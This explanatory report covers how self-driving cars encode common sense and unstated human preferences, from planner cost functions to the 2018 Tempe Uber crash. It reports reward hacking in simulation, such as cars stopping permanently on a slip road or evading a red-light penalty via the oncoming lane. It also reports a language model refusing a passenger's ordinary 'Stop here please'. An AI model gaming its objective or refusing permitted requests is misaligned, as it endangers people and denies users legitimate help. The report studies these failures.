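# Encoding common sense and unstated human preferences in self-driving cars

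## How a self-driving car decides what to do

A self-driving car is a car in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Research prototypes date back to the 1980s, and robotaxis (cars for hire that software drives, with or without a safety monitor aboard) are now common in parts of the United States. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities by December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. A robotaxi passenger enters a destination and may hope for a quick trip, but doesn't think to tell the car to stop at red lights, avoid pedestrians and ignore a plastic bag drifting across the lane, because human drivers do all this without being asked.

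An *implicit preference* is something people want from a drive but do not say, because they assume any driver knows it. *Common sense* is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and customs that lets a driver judge unfamiliar situations. Ignoring the bag takes both, because the driver must want to avoid needless stops and know that a bag is harmless. In The Next Web's *Snowmen can't walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that drivers steer around broken glass but head straight for a flock of pigeons, because they expect the birds to fly off. She argued that most people could not list everything they know of this kind, and that much of it has never been written down, which makes it hard to program into a computer.

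Discussions of self-driving cars often confuse three kinds of knowledge. The first is what is there, such as whether the upright shape beside the road is a tree or a person. The second is what people want. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* suggests that researchers should spend less time on whom a car should kill when a fatal crash is unavoidable, and more on everyday questions, such as how fast to drive a passenger who has a connection to catch. The third is what the rules require, such as stopping at a red light even when the passenger is late. Improving one kind of knowledge does not correct errors in another. For example, if the software mistakes a person for a tree, a strong built-in concern for human life will not protect that person.

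### One second on the approach to a crossing

Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) is approaching a pedestrian crossing 40 metres ahead, with no traffic lights. Someone 3 metres from the car's lane is walking towards the road. (The numbers are invented, but ordinary.) In the classical design, the software works through this scene in a fixed sequence of stages, which it repeats many times a second. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes each stage.

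Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw data. The part of the software called *perception* reduces this data to objects with positions, types and speeds, such as "pedestrian, 3 metres from the lane, approaching at 1.4 metres per second". It also marks which surfaces the car can drive on.

The car then predicts what will happen over the next several seconds. If the pedestrian keeps walking at a steady pace, they will enter the lane after about 2.1 seconds and take another 2.5 seconds to cross its 3.5 metres. At its present speed, the car will reach the crossing after 3 seconds, when the pedestrian would be about 1.2 metres into the lane and in front of the car. But people also stop at kerbs, so the prediction is better thought of as several possible futures, each with a probability, say 70 per cent that the person walks on and 30 per cent that they wait.

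The *planner* is the part of the software that chooses the car's *trajectory*, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. One candidate trajectory stays at 30 miles per hour and would hit the pedestrian in the more likely future. Another brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and stops in about 30 metres, with 10 metres to spare. At 30 miles per hour the car covers those 10 metres in three quarters of a second, so if the planner waits the full second for a clearer sign of what the pedestrian means to do, the car will have to brake harder, at about 3.4 metres per second squared. A third candidate slows slightly now and leaves the decision to the next round of planning, which is roughly what a person does when they lift their foot off the accelerator and watch which way the pedestrian is looking. A controller then turns the chosen trajectory into commands for the brakes and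 steering.

Physics rules out some of these candidates but does not determine which of the rest is best. Stopping for somebody who is only waiting for a bus irritates the passenger and surprises the driver behind, but carrying on might kill someone. People have to judge how many unnecessary stops to accept in order to lower the risk of a death, and somebody has to build that judgement into the software.

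### Where human wishes can enter

Before the car drives, engineers choose the list of object types it can recognize. If the list includes "pedestrian" but not "child", every stage after perception will treat a six-year-old as a short adult. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) notes that even with a correct label, an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class name, dropping surrounding context that could have improved the decision. In the crossing example, that context might be the bus stop.

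A detailed road map can also hold human expectations, since each speed limit, stop line or crossing in it records how somebody expects cars to behave at that spot. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's maps as an input alongside the sensors, a kind of memory that frees computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign.

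Designers encode preferences most explicitly in the planner's *cost function*, a formula that scores each trajectory so that the planner can look for the lowest cost. (Some designs use a *reward function* and look for the highest reward, which is equivalent.) Each consideration in the formula has a *weight* that sets how much it counts against the others, so the planner can trade seconds of delay against metres of distance from a pedestrian. Where designers do not want a trade, they can impose a *hard constraint*, a condition the planner may never violate. Even a constraint such as "never drive into an occupied crossing" needs a probability threshold, because the planner has only a forecast of whether the crossing will be occupied, which may be 70 per cent on one day and 2 per cent on another. Someone must choose that threshold, and a car that stopped at 2 per cent would stop too often to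 be practical.

Preferences can also enter without anyone writing them down. A network trained on recordings of human driving picks up habits of lane position, merging and giving way. Nebot and Berrio Perez suggest this is one reason such systems feel natural to ride in. Engineers then influence the system by choosing whose driving it learns from and which behaviour to reward afterwards. For some cars, human preferences can also enter during the trip, when the software can send questions to a person working remotely.

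### Separate modules or a single network

The sequence in the crossing example is a *modular* design, in which separate pieces of software each do their own job and pass on their results in an agreed format. This design is useful for encoding preferences because each preference is in a specific part of the software. An engineer who wants cars to leave pedestrians more room can find the relevant weight and change it.

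Modularity also has drawbacks. Mistakes in one module carry through to later ones. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a bad path and possibly a collision. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious problem at the interfaces between modules. The perception module may do well on detection scores that are only weakly related to driving well, and the planner may work from a summary that leaves out information it needs.

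An *end-to-end* design replaces the chain with one learned system that runs from sensor input to driving action. In 1989, a network named ALVINN steered a vehicle from camera images and laser readings with a hidden layer of just 29 units. The term is now used more broadly, and Guan and colleagues point out that many systems with the label still contain recognisable intermediate structure, such as objects, maps and predicted paths. They count as end-to-end because training adjusts these parts together to improve the final driving, whereas a modular team would tune each part for its own test. In an end-to-end system, the habit of giving pedestrians room is spread over a vast number of learned values, so an engineer who wants more of it has to alter the training examples or the rewards, train again, and test whether the change worked.

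Tesla comes closest to using a single network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules in 2024 with one neural network that turns camera input into driving controls. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups the companies Wayve and Waabi with Tesla.

Waymo's approach is deliberately somewhere in between. The company began with many specialised models and has merged them into fewer, larger ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that feed a third. The first is fast and fuses camera, lidar and radar data. The second is a slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn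 around or take another route. The third component predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. Waymo can train the whole system end to end, but the system still outputs explicit objects and road features. A separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

Waymo says that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar. It has a commercial interest in saying so, since, as Axios observes, the standards it recommends also favour the company with the longest head start. Waymo's own cars have had safety problems despite their checking layer. In November 2026 it suspended freeway service in all its markets after California barred it from the state's freeways because its cars had entered active construction zones, Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reported. The company filed two recalls, which are formal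 corrections of safety defects and, for these cars, often software updates. Nebot and Berrio Perez claim that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond sensibly to construction zones and odd pedestrians without specific programming, but they offer little measurement to support this, so neither design yet appears proven.

### Who supplies the missing judgement

Cars with the same architecture can differ in who is responsible for the driving. *Driver assistance* steers and brakes while a human remains responsible for supervising it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the version in customers' cars, is driver assistance even though it can handle an entire trip, because the owner must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In driverless operation, nobody aboard has that duty. The usual standard for classifying these systems is SAE J3016, which defines levels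 from 0 to 5. A robotaxi without a human driver is normally Level 4, which means that the system does all the driving and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails, but only within stated areas or conditions, called the *operational design domain*.

Tesla also runs robotaxis with no human supervisor in the car, including the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab began carrying the public in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas that November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

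Whether a person is supervising matters for any claim that a car has common sense. A supervising driver supplies whatever the software lacks, often with a touch of the brake that they soon forget, so a good record under supervision reflects both the driver and the software. Waymo makes this argument against companies that hope to develop driver assistance into full autonomy, and although the argument serves Waymo's interests, it seems right. Miles without a supervisor are therefore better evidence of the software's ability, and some companies have far more of them than others. Waymo reports over 200 million. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cites a figure of 608,130 from Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report for Dallas, Tesla's second-busiest city, between January and October 2026.

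Even these cars can get help from people. In *remote assistance*, staff elsewhere respond to a car's requests for help or suggest a course without steering it directly. They might identify an object, interpret a hand gesture or approve a manoeuvre proposed by the software. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from *remote driving*, in which a distant person steers or brakes in real time. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, which is too few to be secretly driving the fleet.

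Companies differ in how much control they give staff over their vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told United States senator Edward Markey that staff at Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, can only advise a truck, and that the truck acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. Tesla told Markey in a letter that, as a last resort, its staff may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

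Remote assistance adds human common sense to a self-driving car's decisions, but it also adds human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the American transport accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped one morning that January for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but here the software would have had to override the answer to its own question.

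Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, thinks the dispute over whether remote assistants "drive" is a distraction. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe in combination. Outsiders have little information with which to judge this. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies, but it gives no count. Staff in Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their assistants step in, and all seven declined to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

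## What passengers want but do not say

Writers on AI safety often illustrate a badly stated goal with a passenger who tells a robotaxi, "get me to the airport as fast as you can". In the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an obedient car delivers its passenger covered in vomit and chased by helicopters.

Without saying so, the passenger expects the car to stop at red lights and keep to the speed limit, or near it. They want to arrive without feeling sick, and they don't want the car to hurt or frighten anyone. They also want to be dropped near the right terminal, at a kerb where stopping is legal, with time to unload their bags. They may not even care much about speed, since someone whose flight leaves in four hours probably just means "don't dawdle".

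### A planner that minimises travel time

Now suppose the planner's cost function has a single term, the number of seconds until the car reaches the terminal. The numbers here are invented, like those for the pedestrian crossing. The route includes a right-angle bend with a radius of 20 metres. Sideways acceleration in a bend equals speed squared divided by radius, so a driver who keeps it to a comfortable 2 metres per second squared takes the bend at 6.3 metres per second, or 14 miles per hour. Dry tyres can hold about 8 metres per second squared, which allows 28 miles per hour. The planner chooses 28 because that saves two and a half seconds and its formula doesn't include the fourfold increase in sideways force.

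A planner that minimises travel time alone would wait at a red light only if driving into the cross traffic would take longer. At the airport, it would count the trip as finished when the car reached the building, so it would score stopping in the middle lane of the drop-off road the same as stopping at the kerb.

A planner that minimizes only travel time would still avoid some crashes, because a wrecked car never arrives. But if the designers count a crash as an hour's delay, the planner would accept any crash risk below 30 in 3,600, or 1 in 120, to save 30 seconds. Forcing a cyclist off the road might not slow the car at all, so the planner would have no reason to avoid it.

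Something similar has happened in simulation. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers first gave simulated cars a large reward for speed. The cars learned only to accelerate, and soon crashed. After the researchers cut the reward, the cars eventually learned to change lanes to survive longer, but then kept switching between empty lanes, so the researchers had to add a reward for staying on the right.

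### Why the list stays incomplete

A well-known argument holds that designers who try to fix the cost function by adding the missing items will never finish. It combines three claims: whatever the objective omits does not affect the planner's choices, people cannot state in advance everything they care about, and a strong optimiser (a procedure that searches very effectively for the best score) will exploit the omissions.

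The claim about indifference is close to true by definition. If the formula doesn't include comfort, two trajectories that differ only in comfort get the same score. That alone would leave comfort to chance. Comfort suffers when it competes with something the formula does include, as it does with speed in the bend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that an optimiser will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

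*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose objective includes only some of the attributes people value. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute requires less of another. The paper proves that if the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. For example, if a car's objective included speed but not comfort, any comfort above the minimum could be exchanged for more speed, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

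How a planner treats an unstated preference depends on whether that preference competes with its stated goal. Headlights don't affect travel time, so a planner that minimises time has no reason to switch them on or off. It also matters whether the planner has to maximise something. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is less obvious when a system only has to bring its variables to plausible values, as with the request "Get me there by ten past six". With 40 minutes to spare, a planner with that goal gains nothing by cornering at the limit of the car's tyres, but it also has no reason to prefer the smoother of two trajectories that both arrive in time.

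Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher who studies how people interact with robots, told Quanta Magazine that people say they want "Collision avoidance" from an autonomous car, but turn out to have many other preferences. A car built to be extremely safe drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind, because its programmers had told it to avoid contact with moving objects.

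Passengers don't have to write the whole list themselves, because traffic law already contains much of it, including the red lights, the speed limit, the pedestrian's right of way and the places where a car may stop. Following the law would prevent the most alarming parts of the airport story, but not the vomiting. Traffic law offers little guidance on nausea or plastic bags, and it sets a maximum speed without settling which lower speed is sensible.

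Engineers can also extend the list after the car goes into service. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, at least in theory, a machine can keep producing value if people regularly revise its objective. People seem unable to state everything in advance, but this matters less for a product that receives software updates. But somebody may get stuck behind a stalled car, or suffer something worse, before the engineers learn what they left out. Russell concluded that machines should instead learn what people want and remain uncertain about it.

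Optimisers in simulated traffic have exploited omissions in their objectives. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulation in which cars join a motorway from a slip road. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. One computer-controlled car learned to stop permanently on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then flowed quickly, but the cars behind the stopped one were stuck.

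In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), simulated cars trained among copies of themselves, with a penalty for running red lights. They learned to avoid the penalty by crossing the junction through the oncoming lane. The researchers, who hope to use the software on the roads of Tartu, Estonia, suggest adding a penalty for being in the junction while the light is red. The training method in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closes a similar gap by checking a planned path at every second from one to five, because checking only the third and fifth seconds would let the path wander in between.

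### How much room a car has to exploit a gap

Driving is far narrower than human life in general. A car steers, accelerates and brakes, and it does not need to know its passenger's views on marriage or art. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* suggests, however, that driving on any road without supervision might require artificial general intelligence, meaning software with the full range of human abilities. The difficulties it lists include sinkholes, landslides, and people who box the car in, stand in its path to delay it, or pose as road workers to rob it. It argues that a car that only follows rules would handle these worse than a person would.

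In most cases, meeting passengers' unstated wants takes knowledge of people and roads more than a longer list of preferences. Driverless fleets already carry passengers in many cities with some help from remote staff, so a car can evidently drive without a complete account of what people value. Waymo's trouble with construction zones suggests that untidy roads are still difficult.

A planner may also have too few options to do much damage. Suppose it chooses among five lawful speeds in each of three lanes. None of these 15 candidates involves the pavement or the oncoming lane, so even a formula that counts only travel time will produce fairly ordinary driving. The engineers expressed their unstated preferences by choosing which options to include. But the short list makes the planner inflexible. If a fallen tree blocks the road, the car can't go around it unless one of the options is to cross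 the centre line.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give this objection some theoretical support. They study objectives that score outcomes, such as arriving early, and ignore how the machine achieved them. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable machine with such a fixed objective tends to produce a catastrophe, and a safe objective would need an impractical amount of information about what its designer wants. But random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and limiting the machine's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. Much of traffic law also falls outside their theorem because it judges actions directly. Running a red light, for example, is illegal even if it causes no harm.

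Still, the cars that dodged the red-light penalty were not especially capable. Each ran on a network of about 600,000 learned parameters, which the researchers call tiny by modern standards, but it was free to steer into the oncoming lane. An omission in the objective will usually cause a nuisance, such as a needless stop, when a car has few actions to choose from, but it can cause a crash when the car can steer anywhere to raise its score.

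### When wishes conflict

Some requests are hard even for a planner with a good list. Suppose a passenger says "stop here" while the car is beside a cycle lane. *Vision and Language* (2026) notes that phrases like "right here" may be clear to a person but ambiguous to a model. It suggests treating instructions as *soft constraints*, which the planner tries to satisfy within the traffic rules and checks again as the scene changes. A human driver does much the same, taking "stop here" to mean "stop at the next good place". The car should drive on and stop round the corner, because the passenger will usually have only a short walk, while a cyclist could be seriously hurt by hitting an opening door or swerving into traffic to get round the car. But another 100 metres is a bigger imposition on a passenger who uses a wheelchair or is about to be sick, and the planner can't identify these cases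 from the words "stop here" alone.

A medical emergency gives a passenger more reason to hurry, but speeding remains just as dangerous for everyone else. On a clear five-mile road to the hospital, driving at 40 miles per hour instead of 30 saves two and a half minutes. This could occasionally matter, and many people would forgive a human driver who did it. But a robotaxi company's software cannot easily verify an emergency, and passengers who are late for flights would soon learn to claim one. As a default, it seems better for the car to obey the law and help in other ways, such as heading for the nearest emergency department, dropping other stops and connecting the passenger to someone who can send an ambulance.

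Passengers and people outside the car also have conflicting interests on ordinary trips. A philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford's automotive research centre wrote in The Conversation that any car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the last second. Nobody would accept cars that slow, so engineers have to decide how much risk to impose on pedestrians to save passengers time. Unlike a driver's choice, theirs can affect every car in a fleet.

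Copying human drivers would not settle the matter fairly. The same article reports research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross, and the Black pedestrians waited a third longer. Companies also have a commercial reason to favor passengers over pedestrians, because passengers pay for the ride and can complain if it is slow.

### What cars do with spoken requests

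A Waymo passenger who asks for a faster trip to the airport will not change how the car drives. In August 2026, Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) announced a voice assistant for Waymo's purpose-built Ojai cars. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), passengers can ask the assistant to adjust the air conditioning or pull the car over, but it has no other control over the car's movement or route and cannot see live driving data. Wong, who found a version of the assistant's instructions in the code of Waymo's app before the release, reports that they ran to more than 1,200 lines. Because the assistant is separate from the planner, passengers cannot use it to change the planner's objective.

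*LLM4AD* (2024) describes Talk2Drive, which sends a passenger's spoken request to GPT-4, a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots), along with the car's speed, the speed limit, the weather and the traffic. GPT-4 returns settings, such as a target speed, that conventional driving software uses to drive the car. A separate check blocks unsafe settings, including any speed above the limit, so a passenger who says "Drive as fast as you can", one of the sample requests, gets the speed limit at most.

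Seven drivers tried Talk2Drive in a Lexus on a test track and in a stadium car park, always with a person in the driver's seat. They did not know whether they were using Talk2Drive or a simpler system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate", and they took over whenever they were dissatisfied with the driving. Talk2Drive cut the takeover rate by 56 to 100 per cent, depending on the setting and how direct the request was. In the worst group of highway requests, the rate fell from 0.77 to 0.31. The sample was small, however, and a keyword system was bound to struggle with hints like "I feel a bit motion-sick right now."

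The safety check also had limits. When the car was not meant to yield at the intersection, the average time to collision (the time until impact if nobody changes course or speed) was between 0.89 and 1.04 seconds, below the researchers' safety threshold of 1.5 seconds. Human drivers averaged 1.14 seconds, which was only slightly better.

Talk2Drive also stored passengers' comments for later trips. In one sample entry, someone on the way to urgent care judged the drive "A little bit too fast", so even passengers who need medical care may not want to go as fast as possible. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) tested a smaller model that ran in the car. The takeover rate fell from 19.44 to 5.56 per cent for direct requests and from 36.11 to 8.33 per cent for the most indirect ones. The baseline was a car on its default settings, which is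 again easy to beat.

A later bench test of Talk2Drive's software was less encouraging. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, spoke 30 commands to it with each of four language models. When a researcher said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Another time, the speech recogniser turned "Slow down and move to the right lane" into an empty message, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded with a lane change to the left. The researchers say their test shows that such failures can happen but does not measure how often.

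The three faster models took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds on average from speech to action. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour with that delay, then braking gently at 3 metres per second squared, would stop 54 to 79 metres past where its passenger said "stop here". The slowest response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds.

Designers can reduce misunderstandings by accepting fewer requests. The assistant in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) interprets everything a passenger says as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and asks for confirmation before acting. This is sensible for the airport trip, but less so for a passenger who needs to stop at once. In *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city, moving cars always refuse to open a door or the boot or to play video. They suggest stopping first, or playing music instead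 of the video.

Refusing dangerous driving requests is harder to get right, and results vary widely. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) reports a system that, in a test of 138 requests, blocked all 23 unsafe ones, such as tailgating or running a red light, and blocked no safe ones. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the researchers wrote the test set themselves.

*SafeDriveVLA* (2026) tested *vision-language-action models*, which are vision-language models that also output driving actions, in simulations where instructions conflicted with the scene. A model called SimLingo had 166 collisions when set to follow instructions and 60 when set to prioritise safety. The paper's own model, built to notice such conflicts, still had 38.

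*Language2Drive* (2026) tested seven systems on six requests that conflicted with safety, the law or what was physically possible, including speeding, tailgating and cutting in dangerously. Only two systems did anything forbidden, one twice and the other once. But four of the seven failed both cases that called for a safe refusal, so a car can evidently not carry out a passenger's dangerous request and still drive unsafely.

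## Telling people from trees, bags and poles

A car that refuses every dangerous request can still hit someone if its software has mislabelled them. The software's labels carry value judgements as well as facts. The planner treats an object labelled "pedestrian" as something that may step into the road and that the car must not hit, and one labelled "plastic bag" as something that may blow about and that the car can hit without doing harm.

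### From sensor readings to a predicted path

A neural network trained on labelled examples gives an upright shape beside the road a score for each possible label, perhaps 0.90 for "tree", 0.08 for "pole" and 0.02 for "person". Each score is the network's *confidence* in that label. It can be treated as a probability only if the network is *calibrated*, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the objects it scores at 0.02 for "person" are people.

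The software then links successive readings of the same object into a *track* to work out how the object is moving. If the sensors take ten readings a second, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between readings. If each reading is typically out by 10 centimetres, the difference between two of them is typically out by 14, so a speed based on two successive readings could be wrong by the person's entire walking speed. Comparing readings one second apart reduces the error to a tenth of that. The software therefore can't tell much from a new track about whether an object is moving or standing still, and if it loses the track, it has to start again.

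A self-driving car also has to keep track of objects when something blocks its view of them. Melanie Mitchell noted in The Next Web that babies two to five months old know that an object hidden behind another still exists. Engineers have to build this knowledge into the car's tracking software. When a parked van hides a cyclist, the software keeps the cyclist on its list for a while and estimates where they are.

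The last step is to predict where the object will go. Software usually bases this on the object's track and label, since cars tend to follow lanes and trees stay put. The car needs common sense about objects to do this well. Mitchell pointed out that people will plough through a pile of snow but drive around a carefully built snowman. Software that labelled the snowman a pedestrian would be right to steer around it, but might stop to let it cross the road, which a person wouldn't do.

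### When to brake for a plastic bag

Suppose something is in the lane ahead and the software isn't sure whether it is a person. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *H* the cost of hitting a person and *B* the cost of braking needlessly. To keep things simple, assume that braking always prevents the collision and that carrying on always causes it. Carrying on then has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, so the car should brake if

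*p* × *H* > *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / *H*.

If the penalty is 10,000 for hitting a person and 1 for a needless stop, the threshold is 1/10,000. These numbers are invented, and 10,000 is arguably far too low, since it implies that designers would let the car hit one person to avoid 10,001 needless stops. A higher penalty for hitting a person would lower the threshold further.

Now suppose the perception system gives every plastic bag a 0.001 chance of being a person. If injuring a person counts as 10,000 units of harm and braking counts as 1, the expected harm of carrying on is 10, so the car brakes for every bag. The score is too high, because far fewer than one in 1,000 of the things that look like plastic bags are people. If the scores were calibrated, braking would be sensible, since 1,000 stops would include 999 needless ones, with a total harm of 999, and one that prevented an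 injury counted as 10,000.

An engineer who can't quickly improve the scores may be tempted to raise the threshold. Suppose a fleet encounters 100,000 bags and 1,000 people in its lanes, and that the scores vary from one object to the next. The results might look like this:

| Brake if the score for "person" exceeds | Needless stops | People missed | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
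| 0.01 | 5,000 | 2 | 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 10 | 100,500 |

Raising the threshold to 0.01 avoids 95,000 needless stops, but the cars no longer brake for two of the people. Under the formula, this is an improvement, because only about 1 in 47,500 of the objects that scored between 0.0001 and 0.01 was a person. Raising it to 0.1 avoids another 4,500 stops but misses eight more people, which is much worse. The best threshold depends on how the scores go wrong, and engineers can only learn that from large numbers of real encounters, including rare ones with people who look like bags.

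It would be better to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the car watches the object for a moment and sees it lift off the ground, and that this is ten times as likely for a bag as for a person. The probability that the object is a person then falls from 0.001 to about 0.0001. A second, independent observation of the same strength lowers it to about 0.00001, well below the original threshold, and the car can drive on without accepting more risk to people. Slowing slightly gives the car time to make these observations and is much less disruptive than a full stop. But two images taken a tenth of a second apart by the same camera are hardly independent, because whatever made the bag look like a coat in one will probably do so in the other.

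The harm from a needless stop also varies. On an empty road it might be a few seconds' delay and a jolt, but with a lorry close behind, braking hard could cause a crash. If the lorry raises the harm from 1 to 20, the threshold rises to 0.002, and the car should drive over a bag that it would have stopped for on an empty road.

This risk is real, although much of the published evidence describes older software. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said that self-driving cars seemed to suffer rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of human drivers. It also reported that by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no apparent reason. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi stopped in the middle of a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car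 would turn, but that car was going too fast to do so. The oncoming car hit the robotaxi, and passengers in both were injured.

The stories about bags are old too. Dorsa Sadigh's story of the stalled car appeared in Quanta Magazine in 2020, and Mitchell's article is from 2021. Mitchell doubted that more training data or more explicit rules would solve the problem. Driverless fleets are now common in several cities, which suggests that needless stops have become rare enough to tolerate, but not that the software can now reliably identify bags.

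### How changing labels hid a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The investigators' timeline shows what it did instead:

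| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
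| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's tracking history when predicting its path. It had several seconds of readings of a woman crossing the road, but kept treating her as a new object. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it based the prediction partly on that label. The software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane, so it predicted that she would pass beside the car. "Bicycle" was a reasonable label for a woman pushing one, but it implied the wrong motion.

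Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted that the pedestrian would cross. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk, though it could sometimes predict a crossing elsewhere from their speed if it labelled them consistently. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking. Human drivers know that people cross away from crosswalks, so this was a gap in the software's common sense as well as a tracking error.

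The lost tracks mattered because the car had time to stop. It was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second), and its software limited how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop. When the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the woman, so a correct prediction could still have prevented the crash. The software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop.

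The car then waited another second before responding. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car didn't alert the operator until the second was over. By then, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it planned only a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake as hard as it could just to make a crash less severe.

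This was a very dangerous way to avoid needless stops, because the wait applied exactly when the software had concluded that a collision was imminent, and at 45 miles per hour the car travelled 20 metres during it. Uber had some reason to worry about needless stops. Other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded over the previous 18 months, although the report does not specify how many of these resulted from needless braking. Uber was counting on the operator to make up for the delay, but she was looking down towards her mobile phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

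After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions when the label changed, treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian, and no longer waited before emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber said that removing the wait had not caused more false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, which gives a car more time to decide.

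Volvo, the car's maker, also simulated its own emergency braking system, which was off while Uber's software was driving. In 20 variations of the woman's movements, the system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the system might have done worse in reality. Still, the results suggest that a much simpler system, with no plan for the whole journey, could have prevented the death or made it less likely.

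Keeping the track when the label changes seems clearly right, but the tracker must correctly determine whether the "vehicle" in one reading and the "bicycle" in the next are the same object. If it wrongly links a parked car to a cyclist emerging from behind it, it assigns the car's history of standing still to the cyclist.

### A utility pole with a low damage score

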